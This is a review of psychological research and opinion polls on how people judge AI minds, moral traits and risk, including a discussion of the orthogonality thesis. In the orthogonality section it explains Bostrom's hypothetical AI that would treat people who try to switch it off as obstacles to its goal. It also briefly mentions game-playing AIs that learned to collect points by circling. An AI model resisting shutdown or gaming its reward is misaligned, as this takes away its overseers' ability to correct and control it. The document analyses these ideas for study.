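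About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Simmons reports that those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. They did not rate the shared attributes as less essential, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. In a later experiment, just mentioning that AI was improving had the same effect.

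"Essential" here means important to being human, which is not quite the hidden nature that Keil and Gelman study. A reader might rate love as more essential because the article made her think about how people differ from machines, without believing that love comes from an essence. The experiments also don't show that readers became afraid of AI.

Writing for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that participants read these articles in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI. Chatbots today have recognizable personalities and can be funny, so some of the ten attributes may now seem less distinctive.

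Distinctiveness threat is the feeling that a group is losing what sets it apart. Robots that could disregard commands produced it in the earlier experiments on autonomy. Xu and colleagues studied it in three experiments with 920 people in China. In one, 350 participants read either that robots such as ChatGPT have reached a remarkable level of agency or that robots such as the Roomba still have very little. The first text produced more distinctiveness threat than the second (d = 0.84). It also lowered the rated importance of agency in being human from 5.27 to 4.85 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.48), while the importance of experience hardly changed (6.19 and 6.12).

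In a mediation analysis, threat accounted for about a fifth of the effect on the importance of agency. Another experiment therefore manipulated threat directly, by telling people either that robots' behavior is enough to show that robots have agency like ours or that it isn't. People who read that it is enough rated the importance of agency slightly lower, as expected (4.63 versus 4.84, d = 0.23).

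Here people did downgrade an attribute that machines share, an effect Santoro and Monin had looked for and not found. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies used attributes, such as doing computations, that people have long shared with machines and may never have considered very important. The answer scale could also explain the difference. It ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans", so participants who had just read that robots plan and communicate well could move toward the robot end without considering planning any less essential for humans.

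The measure of threat also captures something milder than threat. One of its three statements is that the differences between machines and humans have become "increasingly flimsy". An enthusiast who welcomes this would agree as strongly as someone who dreads it. The text used to make people feel more threatened has a similar problem, because it also made a claim about robots' agency.

*AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which machines with social and emotional abilities led people to see humans, such as employees, as less human and to treat them worse. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities unlike human ones. People therefore don't always respond to humanlike machines by insisting on what is special about humans. Perhaps they distinguish humans from machines more sharply when a machine seems alien than when it seems familiar.

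### When the job seems to need a human

The belief that some traits belong to humans should matter most when AI takes over work that seems to need those traits. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. They then rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential", and how afraid they were of AI in each job.

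For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's potential reached the job's requirement:

matches = Σ [Aₜ ≥ Rₜ], summed over the eight traits

Aₜ is how much of trait t the person thinks AI could have, and Rₜ is how much of it the job needs. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The mismatch is 8 minus the number of matches. Suppose a patient thinks a doctor needs 90 points of sincerity and 85 of competence, and that AI could reach 40 and 95. Of the two, only competence counts as a match. The count ignores the size of a gap, so an AI that falls one point short on sincerity scores the same as one that falls 50 short.

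Each additional match went with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, so someone who thought AI could meet all eight requirements would be only about eight points less afraid, on average, than someone who thought it could meet none. Matches explained just 0.4% of the variation between individual ratings, but 40% when Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each job in each country.

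Averaging accounts for part of this jump, as it did in the 2007 ratings of thirteen characters. The 40% also depends heavily on differences between jobs, and it fell to 15% when the researchers allowed each occupation its own general level of fear. The model can therefore help a health ministry predict whether its citizens will object more to AI doctors or AI care workers, but it is nearly useless for predicting which citizens will object.

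AI judges were the most or second most feared use in all 20 countries, and people feared them more than the model predicted. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. The expected relationship between matches and fear did not appear in the last three. Dong and colleagues decline to speculate about why, since a few exceptions among 20 countries could be chance. They also didn't measure worries about job loss or privacy, which might account for some of the fear.

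Ratings of AI's potential did not by themselves predict fear, either between individuals or between countries. Believing that a machine can't be warm or sincere seems to frighten people only when they want those qualities in whoever does the job.

### Lower estimates and stronger feelings

In the survey by Dong and colleagues, fear was higher where AI seemed to lack the human traits a job needs. In the experiments on distinctiveness, people felt more threatened when AI seemed to have human traits. Both results can be right because they involve different fears. A patient may fear that an AI doctor won't care whether she lives, while a counselor may worry that his own work will be valued less if AI cares about people, or seems to.

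Someone who believes that minds belong to humans could fear both that AI lacks human qualities and that it will intrude on them. For example, he may oppose an AI judge because he expects it to have no real sense of fairness. If it then writes rulings that lawyers admire, he may see it as intruding on something that belongs to humans, and resent it more than someone who never thought fairness was reserved for them.

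Someone with essentialist beliefs about minds may also underestimate AI. If he thinks that long-term planning takes real thought, and that a machine can only pretend to think, he has a reason to doubt that AI could carry out a plan that harms people. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested whether essentialism lowers estimates of what AI can do. The effect probably depends on the task. A chess teacher can believe that a computer doesn't understand the game and still expect it to win, because he has seen the results. He has no such record for tasks like running a political campaign, so he may rely on his beliefs about what machines are.

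None of these researchers gave the same people a test of essentialism and separate questions about AI's capability and danger. A question about worry alone could miss both tendencies, because they could cancel out within one person. For example, a man who is sure that AI will never outwit anyone, but is furious that it is marking his daughter's essays, might answer "somewhat worried".

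## The inference from intelligence to goodness

People who accept that AI could outwit them may still be calm about it because they expect anything that clever to know better than to hurt anyone. They might suppose, for example, that a machine able to run a country would also be wise enough to run it kindly. Armstrong sums up this instinct as the thought that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality. In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), he argues against it by defending the orthogonality thesis.

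### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the standard form of the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Becoming more intelligent would make it better at counting sand but would give it no reason to care about anything else.

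Such an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. An AI whose goal is to count sand can't do so once it no longer exists, so people who tried to switch it off would be obstacles to its goal.

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that intelligent machines will probably have bad goals. It could be true even if every one ever built turned out to be kind. Armstrong points out that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe there is some goal that nobody could ever build a highly capable AI to pursue, not even a society that badly wanted to and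 had a million years to try.

### The philosophical case against it

One argument against the thesis, which Dung attributes to Häggström in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), combines three claims. The first is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The second is that these truths can be known. The third is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human, would discover what is right and want to do it.

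Both views have considerable support among metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

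Dung replies that internalism offers less protection than it seems to. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull to do anything they recommend. Strong internalists accept that she could exist but deny that she is sincerely making moral judgments. By the same reasoning, a machine could explain perfectly why killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalists would conclude only that it had never really judged killing to be wrong. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts motivate whoever fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack what it takes to understand them fully.

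A more modest objection is that intelligence and morality might usually develop together, even if they don't have to. Dung discusses a version by Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung answers that moral reasoning is still an ability, and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to use it to change that goal, since doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. He also points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a score. Designers can train a system to pursue almost any score, including a pointless one, and some game-playing AIs have learned to collect points by moving in circles. But he leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks no matter which score it was trained on.

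*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because evolved intelligence comes with values built in. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be a good objection to the thesis, but it does little to support the grandfather's hope, since a fox's intelligence also comes with values and foxes still kill hens.

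### What people expect of a smarter machine

Psychologists can test whether people reason as if the thesis were false, whether or not it is true. Myers and Everett (2026) did so in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, using nine studies with about 3,900 people in the UK. They report preregistering all nine (recording their plans in advance), but their supplement is inconsistent about Study 1a.

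The first, Pilot A, had 331 people read one of two accounts of what experts expect from AI. In one, AI will probably become far more intelligent than any human. In the other, it could never become smart in the way people are, at least in the near future. Participants then rated near-future AI from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Read that AI won't match humans | Read that AI will surpass humans | d |
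|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 2.57 | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.26 | 3.80 | 0.40 |
| Danger | 4.05 | 5.08 | 0.70 |

Participants linked intelligence to morality, but 3.20 is still below the midpoint of 4. On a separate question, both groups expected AI to be less moral than a human. People seem to expect a smarter machine to be less bad rather than good.

Pilot A also had no neutral group, so the gap could come from either text. The pessimistic one described chatbots as repeating words without understanding them, which might make anyone doubt their morals. Pilot C is more informative. Participants rated an imaginary system, OmegaAI, first when it was comparable to ChatGPT and again after a breakthrough had made it superintelligent. Its morality rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46. In Study 1b, where OmegaAI started with very low intelligence, the rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54. People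 may be more confident that an unintelligent machine can't be moral than that a superintelligent one will be. The step from today's systems to superintelligence matters more for beliefs about the risks of future AI, and the inference from intelligence to goodness looks fairly weak at that step.

A simpler explanation would be the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think better of everything else about someone. Myers and Everett doubt that this is the full explanation. Making an agent more moral generally raised its perceived intelligence more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality, and the effects differed between AI and humans. Under a halo effect, intelligent AI should also have seemed safer, but it mostly didn't.

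People who said they knew a lot about AI made the inference about as strongly as those who didn't.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

"Moral" can refer here to competence or to motivation. Moral competence is the ability to understand moral norms, predict which actions will have good or bad results, and explain why something is wrong. Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. A swindler who targets pensioners may have a lot of moral competence, since he has to know what they would consider a betrayal in order to hide it.

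The inference from intelligence to goodness conflicts with the orthogonality thesis only when it is about an AI's motives. The thesis is about intelligence and goals, and knowledge of ethics isn't a goal. A superintelligence might well understand human morality better than any human does and use that understanding to make paperclips. So people can expect a smarter AI to give better answers to moral questions without disagreeing with Bostrom. But if they expect it to care more about morality just because it is smarter, they are assuming a connection that he denies is necessary.

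Myers and Everett separated the two in their later studies. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. In Study 2b, 362 people read about either OmegaAI or a man named Tom. Each began with very low intelligence and became superintelligent after a breakthrough, in machine learning for OmegaAI and in medicine for Tom. Participants rated the one they read about before and after the breakthrough.

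| What people rated | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.22 to 4.73 (d = 1.52) | 3.22 to 5.63 (d = 1.54) |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 to 4.51 (d = 1.07) | 3.94 to 4.78 (d = 0.56) |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 to 4.52 (d = 1.05) | 4.29 to 4.48 (d = 0.12, not significant) |

Because the same people gave both ratings, d here is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. It isn't strictly comparable with the d from an experiment with two separate groups.

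As expected, competence rose more than motivation, but motivation rose too, and it rose more for OmegaAI than for the human, Tom. This larger rise for the AI is odd, because there are better reasons to link competence and motivation in humans, who depend on one another and often face consequences for behaving badly. Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as natural in humans but as something a machine would have to work out by thinking. OmegaAI also had more room to rise because it started lower than Tom, and it still finished slightly below him. The larger rise for AI didn't appear in Study 2a, which compared separate groups, or in Study 3, which asked people directly how much the breakthrough would change each quality. The evidence that people infer motivation from intelligence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so more for AI.

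The motivation ratings may partly measure something other than perceived good intentions. One of the three questions asks how fair OmegaAI is, including how motivated it is to be unbiased and impartial. A participant might give a high rating because she expects a smart system to make fewer biased mistakes, which is closer to a judgment of competence. A low rating for a very unintelligent AI could also mean that it isn't capable of caring about anything, rather than that it has bad intentions. Some of the rise in ratings may therefore occur because participants see a more intelligent OmegaAI as capable of having motives at all.

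### Why danger goes both ways

If people think intelligence makes a machine kinder, they should also think it makes the machine safer. The danger ratings show no such pattern.

| Study | How the AI differed or changed | Perceived danger | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Won't match humans, or will surpass them | 4.05 and 5.08 | 0.70 |
| Pilot B | No better than current AI, or excels at vaccine research | 4.39 and 4.07 | −0.22 |
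| Pilot C | From ChatGPT's level to superintelligent | 4.06 to 4.89 | 0.80 |
| Pilot D | From a basic system to a superintelligent autonomous agent | 3.92 to 4.81 | 0.68 |
| Study 1a | Very low or extremely high intelligence | 4.38 and 4.39 | 0.00 |
| Study 1b | From very low intelligence to superintelligent | 4.49 to 4.51 | 0.01 |
| Study 2a | Very low or extremely high skill at reaching goals | 4.60 and 4.49 | −0.08 |
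| Study 2b | From very low to superhuman skill at reaching goals | 4.68 to 4.31 | −0.17 |
| Study 3 | As in 2b, but people rated the change itself | Up 12.8 on a scale from −50 to 50 | 0.46 |

Danger rose clearly in four studies, fell slightly in two and didn't reliably change in three. Trust rose in every study except Pilot C, where it fell from 3.82 to 3.64.

Myers and Everett's explanation is that people think a smarter machine could do more harm but would also care more about avoiding it. Which thought is stronger depends on the study, so the effect of intelligence on perceived danger varies, while trust usually goes up.

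Of the studies, Study 3 comes closest to showing that the intuition predicts who is afraid, and not just that people on average have it. For each additional point by which people expected moral motivation to rise, they expected danger to rise by 0.36 points less. On average, they expected OmegaAI's moral motivation to rise by about 14 points, which at that rate would offset about 5 points of danger. Without it, they might have expected danger to rise by 18 points instead of 13. The 5-point estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to about 10. The association may also arise because people who already feel at ease with AI expect it to be both kinder and safer.

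Changing the AI's morality directly gave mixed results. In Study 1b, danger ratings fell from 5.39 to 4.11 when an AI with very low morality became highly moral. They hardly changed in Pilots C and D, where the AI hadn't started out as immoral.

The starting point may matter for intelligence as well. Participants rated an AI of very low intelligence as more dangerous than one like ChatGPT, perhaps because they expected it to blunder. In Pilot B, the less intelligent AI recommended vaccines that made almost no biological sense. Making such an AI intelligent would remove the danger of blunders but add the danger of greater power, and the two could roughly cancel out. When the AI began at about today's level, as in Pilot C, participants had less reason to fear blunders, and the added power may have mattered more. This explanation is only a guess, because it compares studies that used different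 texts. Pilot D also made the AI autonomous, which can raise perceived threat by itself.

The wording of the question matters. Studies 2b and 3 used nearly the same story, but people who rated OmegaAI's danger before and after the breakthrough gave slightly lower ratings afterwards, while people who rated the change directly said the danger had increased. Asking people how a breakthrough affects danger may prompt them to think about what a more powerful machine could do.

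Myers and Everett also suspect that people think of danger mainly as malice. People may see an immoral human as cruel but an immoral AI as ignorant of right and wrong, a problem that more intelligence would fix. Someone who thinks this way would have little reason to fear the sand counter, which isn't cruel and might understand ethics well.

### Right for the wrong reason

The inference may work reasonably well for the AI people use now. Myers and Everett concede that more capable deployed models tend to match human moral judgments more closely. Some evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) compared 52 models and found that larger open-source models gave answers closer to people's than smaller ones did. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in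 Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement improves with size in a regular way and that larger models are also more consistent.

According to Myers and Everett, this is largely because developers train their models to behave well, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. They argue that an equally capable model without such training would be less well aligned with human values. If so, people who trust smarter models are often right, but for the wrong reason, and they would misjudge a capable model if a company skipped the training or someone removed it. Their belief could also make AI less safe, because voters who think that intelligence alone ensures safety have less reason to demand the work that does.

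The Moral Machine studies fit this account only loosely, because both treat model size itself as important. Larger models may simply learn more from their training text about what people consider right, which would be a gain in competence. The dilemmas can't show much more than competence, because a model, like the swindler, can make the same choice as most people just by predicting or reproducing their judgment.

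### From intelligence to consciousness

People may make a similar leap from intelligence to consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes intelligence as mainly about doing, such as solving a crossword or assembling furniture, and consciousness as mainly about being, such as tasting coffee. Humans know they are conscious and think they are intelligent, so they assume the two always go together.

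Seth blames three biases. Anthropocentrism leads people to treat the human case as the standard one. Human exceptionalism leads them to see abilities such as language as marks of a special kind of being. Anthropomorphism then leads them to attribute other human qualities to a machine that has one of these abilities. As evidence, he compares ChatGPT with AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures. The two are rather similar internally, but as far as he knows, nobody has claimed that AlphaFold is conscious.

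The comparison is good, though it suggests that language, rather than intelligence in general, persuades people. The survey evidence also limits how common the inference can be. In Chen and colleagues' survey, people rated language models fairly high on cognitive abilities and close to the bottom of the scale on emotional ones. At least when asked, most people don't seem to think that a machine that reasons must also feel.

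The inference has some merit. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth accepts that intelligence and consciousness may be linked in practice. Feeling regret, for example, plausibly requires the ability to think through the consequences of actions and choose between plans. But he objects to assuming that consciousness will arrive automatically as machines get smarter.

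Expecting a clever machine to be good is reassuring, but expecting it to be conscious might be alarming, since people who read that Corion had feelings also assumed that it was autonomous. Expecting consciousness could also lead people to expect goodness, because it is hard to imagine something caring about people without feeling anything. Researchers could test this by repeating Study 2b and telling half of the participants that OmegaAI certainly has no feelings. If its perceived moral motivation then rose much less among those participants, that would suggest that people expect a clever machine to be good because they expect it to be conscious.

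## How much of public worry about AI these intuitions explain

Most Americans were worried about AI in September 2026, even though the belief that a clever machine will also be kind should keep people calm. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The experiments show that changing someone's idea of a machine can shift such fears a little, but researchers need surveys to learn how much of a whole country's fear comes from folk theories of mind.

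### What the polls ask

Pollsters get different levels of worry partly because they ask different questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released two weeks after the Politico poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People can think AI is developing too fast because of their electricity bills, without worrying about human survival.

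YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The question is ambiguous because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might say they are very concerned, since the outcome would be terrible, or not very concerned, since it is unlikely. The Politico question is clearer because it is about how large the risk is.

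None of these questions separates fear of AI itself from fear of the people who control it. When Quinnipiac asked about this directly, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Ideas about machine minds bear mainly on the second fear, since someone can be afraid of a dictator with AI-designed weapons without thinking that the AI wants anything. But people who had to choose one fear may well have both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

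Many Americans also feel that AI is blurring the line between human and nonhuman. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". But 65.9% agreed that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits, so at least 30% agreed with both. Evidently, people can feel that AI threatens human distinctiveness and still expect a lot of good from it.

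### A flat belief and a rising fear

If an intuition caused the growth in worry, it should have become more common as worry grew. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey allows a partial test because its questions have been repeated with new samples of Americans. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) present the survey's first results in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* and describe them as the first nationally representative data on sentient AI.

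In 2021, 18% of respondents thought that some existing AI was sentient. In November 2026 it was 17%, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). Over the same five years, Americans became more worried that AI would harm them personally, other people in the country and future generations.

A simple equation shows why the belief can't have driven the increase:

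W = a + b × S

Suppose worry is 50 percentage points more common among people who think some AI is sentient than among people who don't, which would be a very large gap. A one-point fall in the share who think some AI is sentient would then lower the share of all people who are worried by half a point. Because of sampling error, the share who think so could really have risen by about two points, but that would add only one point to overall worry. Worry could rise by much more only if people who don't think AI is sentient became more worried too.

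However, b itself may have grown. If believers were no more likely to worry than anyone else in 2021 but 50 percentage points more likely in 2026, the 17% who believe would add 8.5 points to W. That would be a large change in what the belief means to people, and there is no evidence of it.

Even if a belief stays equally common over time, it can help explain why some people worry about AI more than others. In many countries, people grew much taller during the twentieth century, mostly because of better food and health, while their genes hardly changed. Genes still explain much of the difference in height among well-fed adults. Similarly, news about AI could have raised everyone's worry while folk theories continued to influence who worries most.

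The test also covers only sentience, while in the crossed Corion experiments autonomy reliably raised perceived harm and sentience did not. In the past few years, companies have released AI agents that work for long periods with little supervision, so belief in AI's autonomy may well have risen. If it did, it could have contributed to the rise in worry.

According to Sentience Institute, more people saw AI as having emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figure had fallen back to its 2021 level. Worry about AI had not returned to its 2021 level. Nobody appears to have tracked dualism or essentialism over these years, but neither seems likely to change much in five years, whether people are born with these intuitions or learn them as children.

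Public worry about AI hasn't risen steadily. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 survey in which 36% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, ten points below YouGov's April 2023 figure. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. Intuitions that change slowly are a poor explanation for worry that fell and then rose.

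### Why liberals became more worried

The increase was also uneven. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity (45% compared with 42%). By 2026, 61% of liberals were worried, compared with 44% of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Folk theories could explain this if liberals' beliefs about minds had changed while conservatives' had not, or if liberals alone had begun to worry because of an intuition they already held. Either is possible, but politics is a simpler explanation. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and people who trust him may have followed his lead.

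The news probably mattered too. Days before the Politico poll, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and the company's chief executive called for AI development to slow down. About half of the people polled thought that AI leaders who give such warnings mean them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many Americans may be worried simply because people who build AI have told them it could kill them.

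Expectations about everyday life seem to have changed less. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. A burst of news about extinction might produce this pattern, though a poll can't establish the cause.

The gap between the parties also depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain.

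### Do people who see more mind in AI fear it more?

Finding out who worries most requires comparing individuals, not just tracking trends. Pauketat and Ladak ran regressions on 2,401 AIMS responses from 2021 and 2023 to estimate what mind perception, anthropomorphism, techno-animism and demographics each added to the prediction when the others were held constant. Mind perception, anthropomorphism and political orientation each predicted all six outcomes, and techno-animism predicted five.

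Those outcomes, however, were forecasts of how people will treat sentient AI, such as whether they will exploit its labor. Perceived threat was one of the predictors, so the regressions show that folk theories are associated with people's forecasts, but not how much of their fear the theories explain.

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, came closer with a separate survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived threat with three statements that robots and AIs may be harmful "to me personally", to people in the USA and to future generations. They also asked whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether humanity will be able to control it.

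The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as threatening also tended to see a risk of extinction and to support bans on some kinds of AI. The second cluster linked seeing more mind in language models with caring about how people treat AI, trusting AI and feeling positive emotions toward it. The two clusters were negatively correlated, so people who saw more mind in language models tended to be less afraid of AI, the opposite of what most accounts of robot fear would predict.

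The reason may be what the researchers counted as mind. They averaged ratings of 14 capacities, which a factor analysis sorted into three groups.

| Group | Capacities |
|---|---|
| Thinking and relating to people | Maintaining goals that are safe for humans, being rational, being friendly, thinking analytically, upholding human values, understanding human values, situational awareness, self-control, self-awareness |
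| Self-direction | Seeking power, having its own motivations, deciding its own goals |
| Feeling | Having feelings, experiencing emotions |

Someone who says that a language model is friendly, upholds human values and keeps its goals safe has more or less said that it isn't dangerous. These capacities belong to the largest group, so they dominate the average. The three capacities closest to autonomy have only a third as much weight.

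A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that fear correlates at −0.3 with the first group and at 0.3 with self-direction, and has no relation to feeling. If the groups are unrelated to each other and count in proportion to their number of capacities, the overall score correlates with fear at

(−0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 3) / √(9² + 3² + 2²) ≈ −0.19

In this example, seeing self-direction in AI is linked to fear as strongly as seeing friendliness is linked to calm, yet the survey would show less fear among people who see more mind in AI. Researchers could check this by correlating fear with perceived self-direction and perceived friendliness separately. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who thought AI was more autonomous worried more, which suggests that perceived self-direction would correlate positively with fear.

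The kind of threat may also matter. Pauketat and Ladak cite earlier work in which people who strongly felt that AI threatened human identity saw more mind in it. A person has to see some human resemblance in an AI to resent it for that resemblance, but not to expect it to cause a disaster.

Wanting AI to be subservient to humans fell outside both clusters and was not clearly related to fear of AI or concern for it. In the 2026 AIMS survey, 85% held this view, so it can't do much to distinguish worried people from calm ones.

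### Rival predictors

Demographic and personal characteristics, the main alternative to folk theories as predictors, predict worry about AI rather badly. The research group Clearer Thinking put them into one regression and explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual had effects worth mentioning, and both were very modest. Politics had no significant effect on overall concern, which fits YouGov's near-equal figures from 2023 better than the gap in 2026. The result for spirituality might interest defenders of the view that dualism causes alarm, but spirituality, like religion, covers much more than a belief about minds.

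Experience with AI predicts worry better than these intuitions do, at least in some surveys. In 2023, YouGov found that 37% of people who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 36% of all respondents were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Self-reported knowledge can be inaccurate, though, and people who are already frightened may read more about the subject.

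The differences between groups can be converted to correlations and compared with the results for folk theories. For two groups of equal size, the correlation is

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that are worried and p is their average.

| Predictor | Result | r | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy of AI (Zhao and colleagues) | Correlation with worry about society | 0.28 | 8% |
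| Seeing AI's interests as matching people's (Zhao and colleagues) | Correlation with worry about society | −0.28 | 8% |
| Use of AI tools (YouGov, 2023) | 63% of frequent users, 37% of people who never use them | 0.26 | 7% |
| Party (YouGov, 2026) | 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans | 0.24 | 6% |
| Ideology (YouGov, 2026) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | 0.17 | 3% |
| Vote in 2024 (Politico, 2026) | 70% of Harris voters, 60% of Trump voters | 0.10 | 1% |
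| Personal characteristics together (Clearer Thinking) | Regression on overall concern | not applicable | 8% |

These comparisons are rough. The figures for use, party, ideology and vote leave out people in the middle, such as moderates and occasional users, which makes those predictors look stronger. Dividing people into worried and not worried makes predictors look weaker, because it ignores how worried each person is.

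Perceived autonomy alone shares about as much variance with worry as a whole set of personal characteristics does. But the comparison favors perceived autonomy because, unlike age or sex, it is itself an opinion about AI, and people reported it on the same questionnaire as their worry. The workplace correction from Podsakoff and colleagues, which is probably too harsh, would reduce the shared variance from 8% to between 1% and 3%.

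The role of trust is harder to judge. In the 2023 survey, people who trusted AI systems saw less risk, but polls on trust in AI companies mostly report how many people trust them, not whether those people worry less. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of AIMS results from 2021 and 2023, reports that 23% of Americans trusted AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders. The questions differ, but trust seems to have been about as low in 2023 as it is now. Like belief in sentience, trust may therefore help to explain who worries but not why worry grew.

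News and fiction don't have a simple effect either. In the survey by Pauketat and colleagues, people who thought reality was coming to match science fiction saw slightly more risk, but they also trusted AI more and felt more positive about it. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared two samples of Americans and estimated how much of the gap in perceived threat between them came from differences in background. Their estimates imply that people who read and watched more about AI felt less threatened, while people who had more kinds of experience with AI, such as talking to one, felt more threatened. Combining these into a single measure of "exposure" could hide both effects.

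### What would be left without the intuitions

Only randomized experiments, such as those on Corion and ShopWise, show that changing what people think about a machine's autonomy or interests changes their fear. The AIMS clusters and all the results in the table are correlational. The trends rule out some explanations for the rise in worry but don't prove any of the others.

The experiments allow a guess at how much worry depends on perceived autonomy. Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and most later experiments found smaller effects. In the nationally representative AIMS sample of 2024, the average rating of perceived threat was 4.72. If people stopped seeing any autonomy in AI and this lowered the rating by half a point, the average would fall to about 4.2, still above the midpoint of 4.

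This estimate could be too low, because reading a page about one imaginary assistant may affect worry less than a settled belief about AI in general does. It could also be too high, since most people don't attribute much agency to AI. But the effect would have to be much larger for perceived autonomy to be the main source of public worry.

### Who answers the questions

Many experiments on beliefs about AI use participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Americans through Prolific's representative-sample option and to 1,099 from panels chosen to match the national population more closely. The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

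| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat (average) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Mind perception (average, 0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Think sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Think sentient AI is impossible | 25% | 25% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |

The Prolific participants were also more educated and more liberal, but such differences don't explain why they felt less threatened than the national sample. Their demographics and experience with AI should have made them feel more threatened, so researchers can't fix the problem just by reweighting participants. The figures for "impossible" were identical, which suggests that the choice of sample isn't why 44% in the study about Emma said AI can never have feelings.

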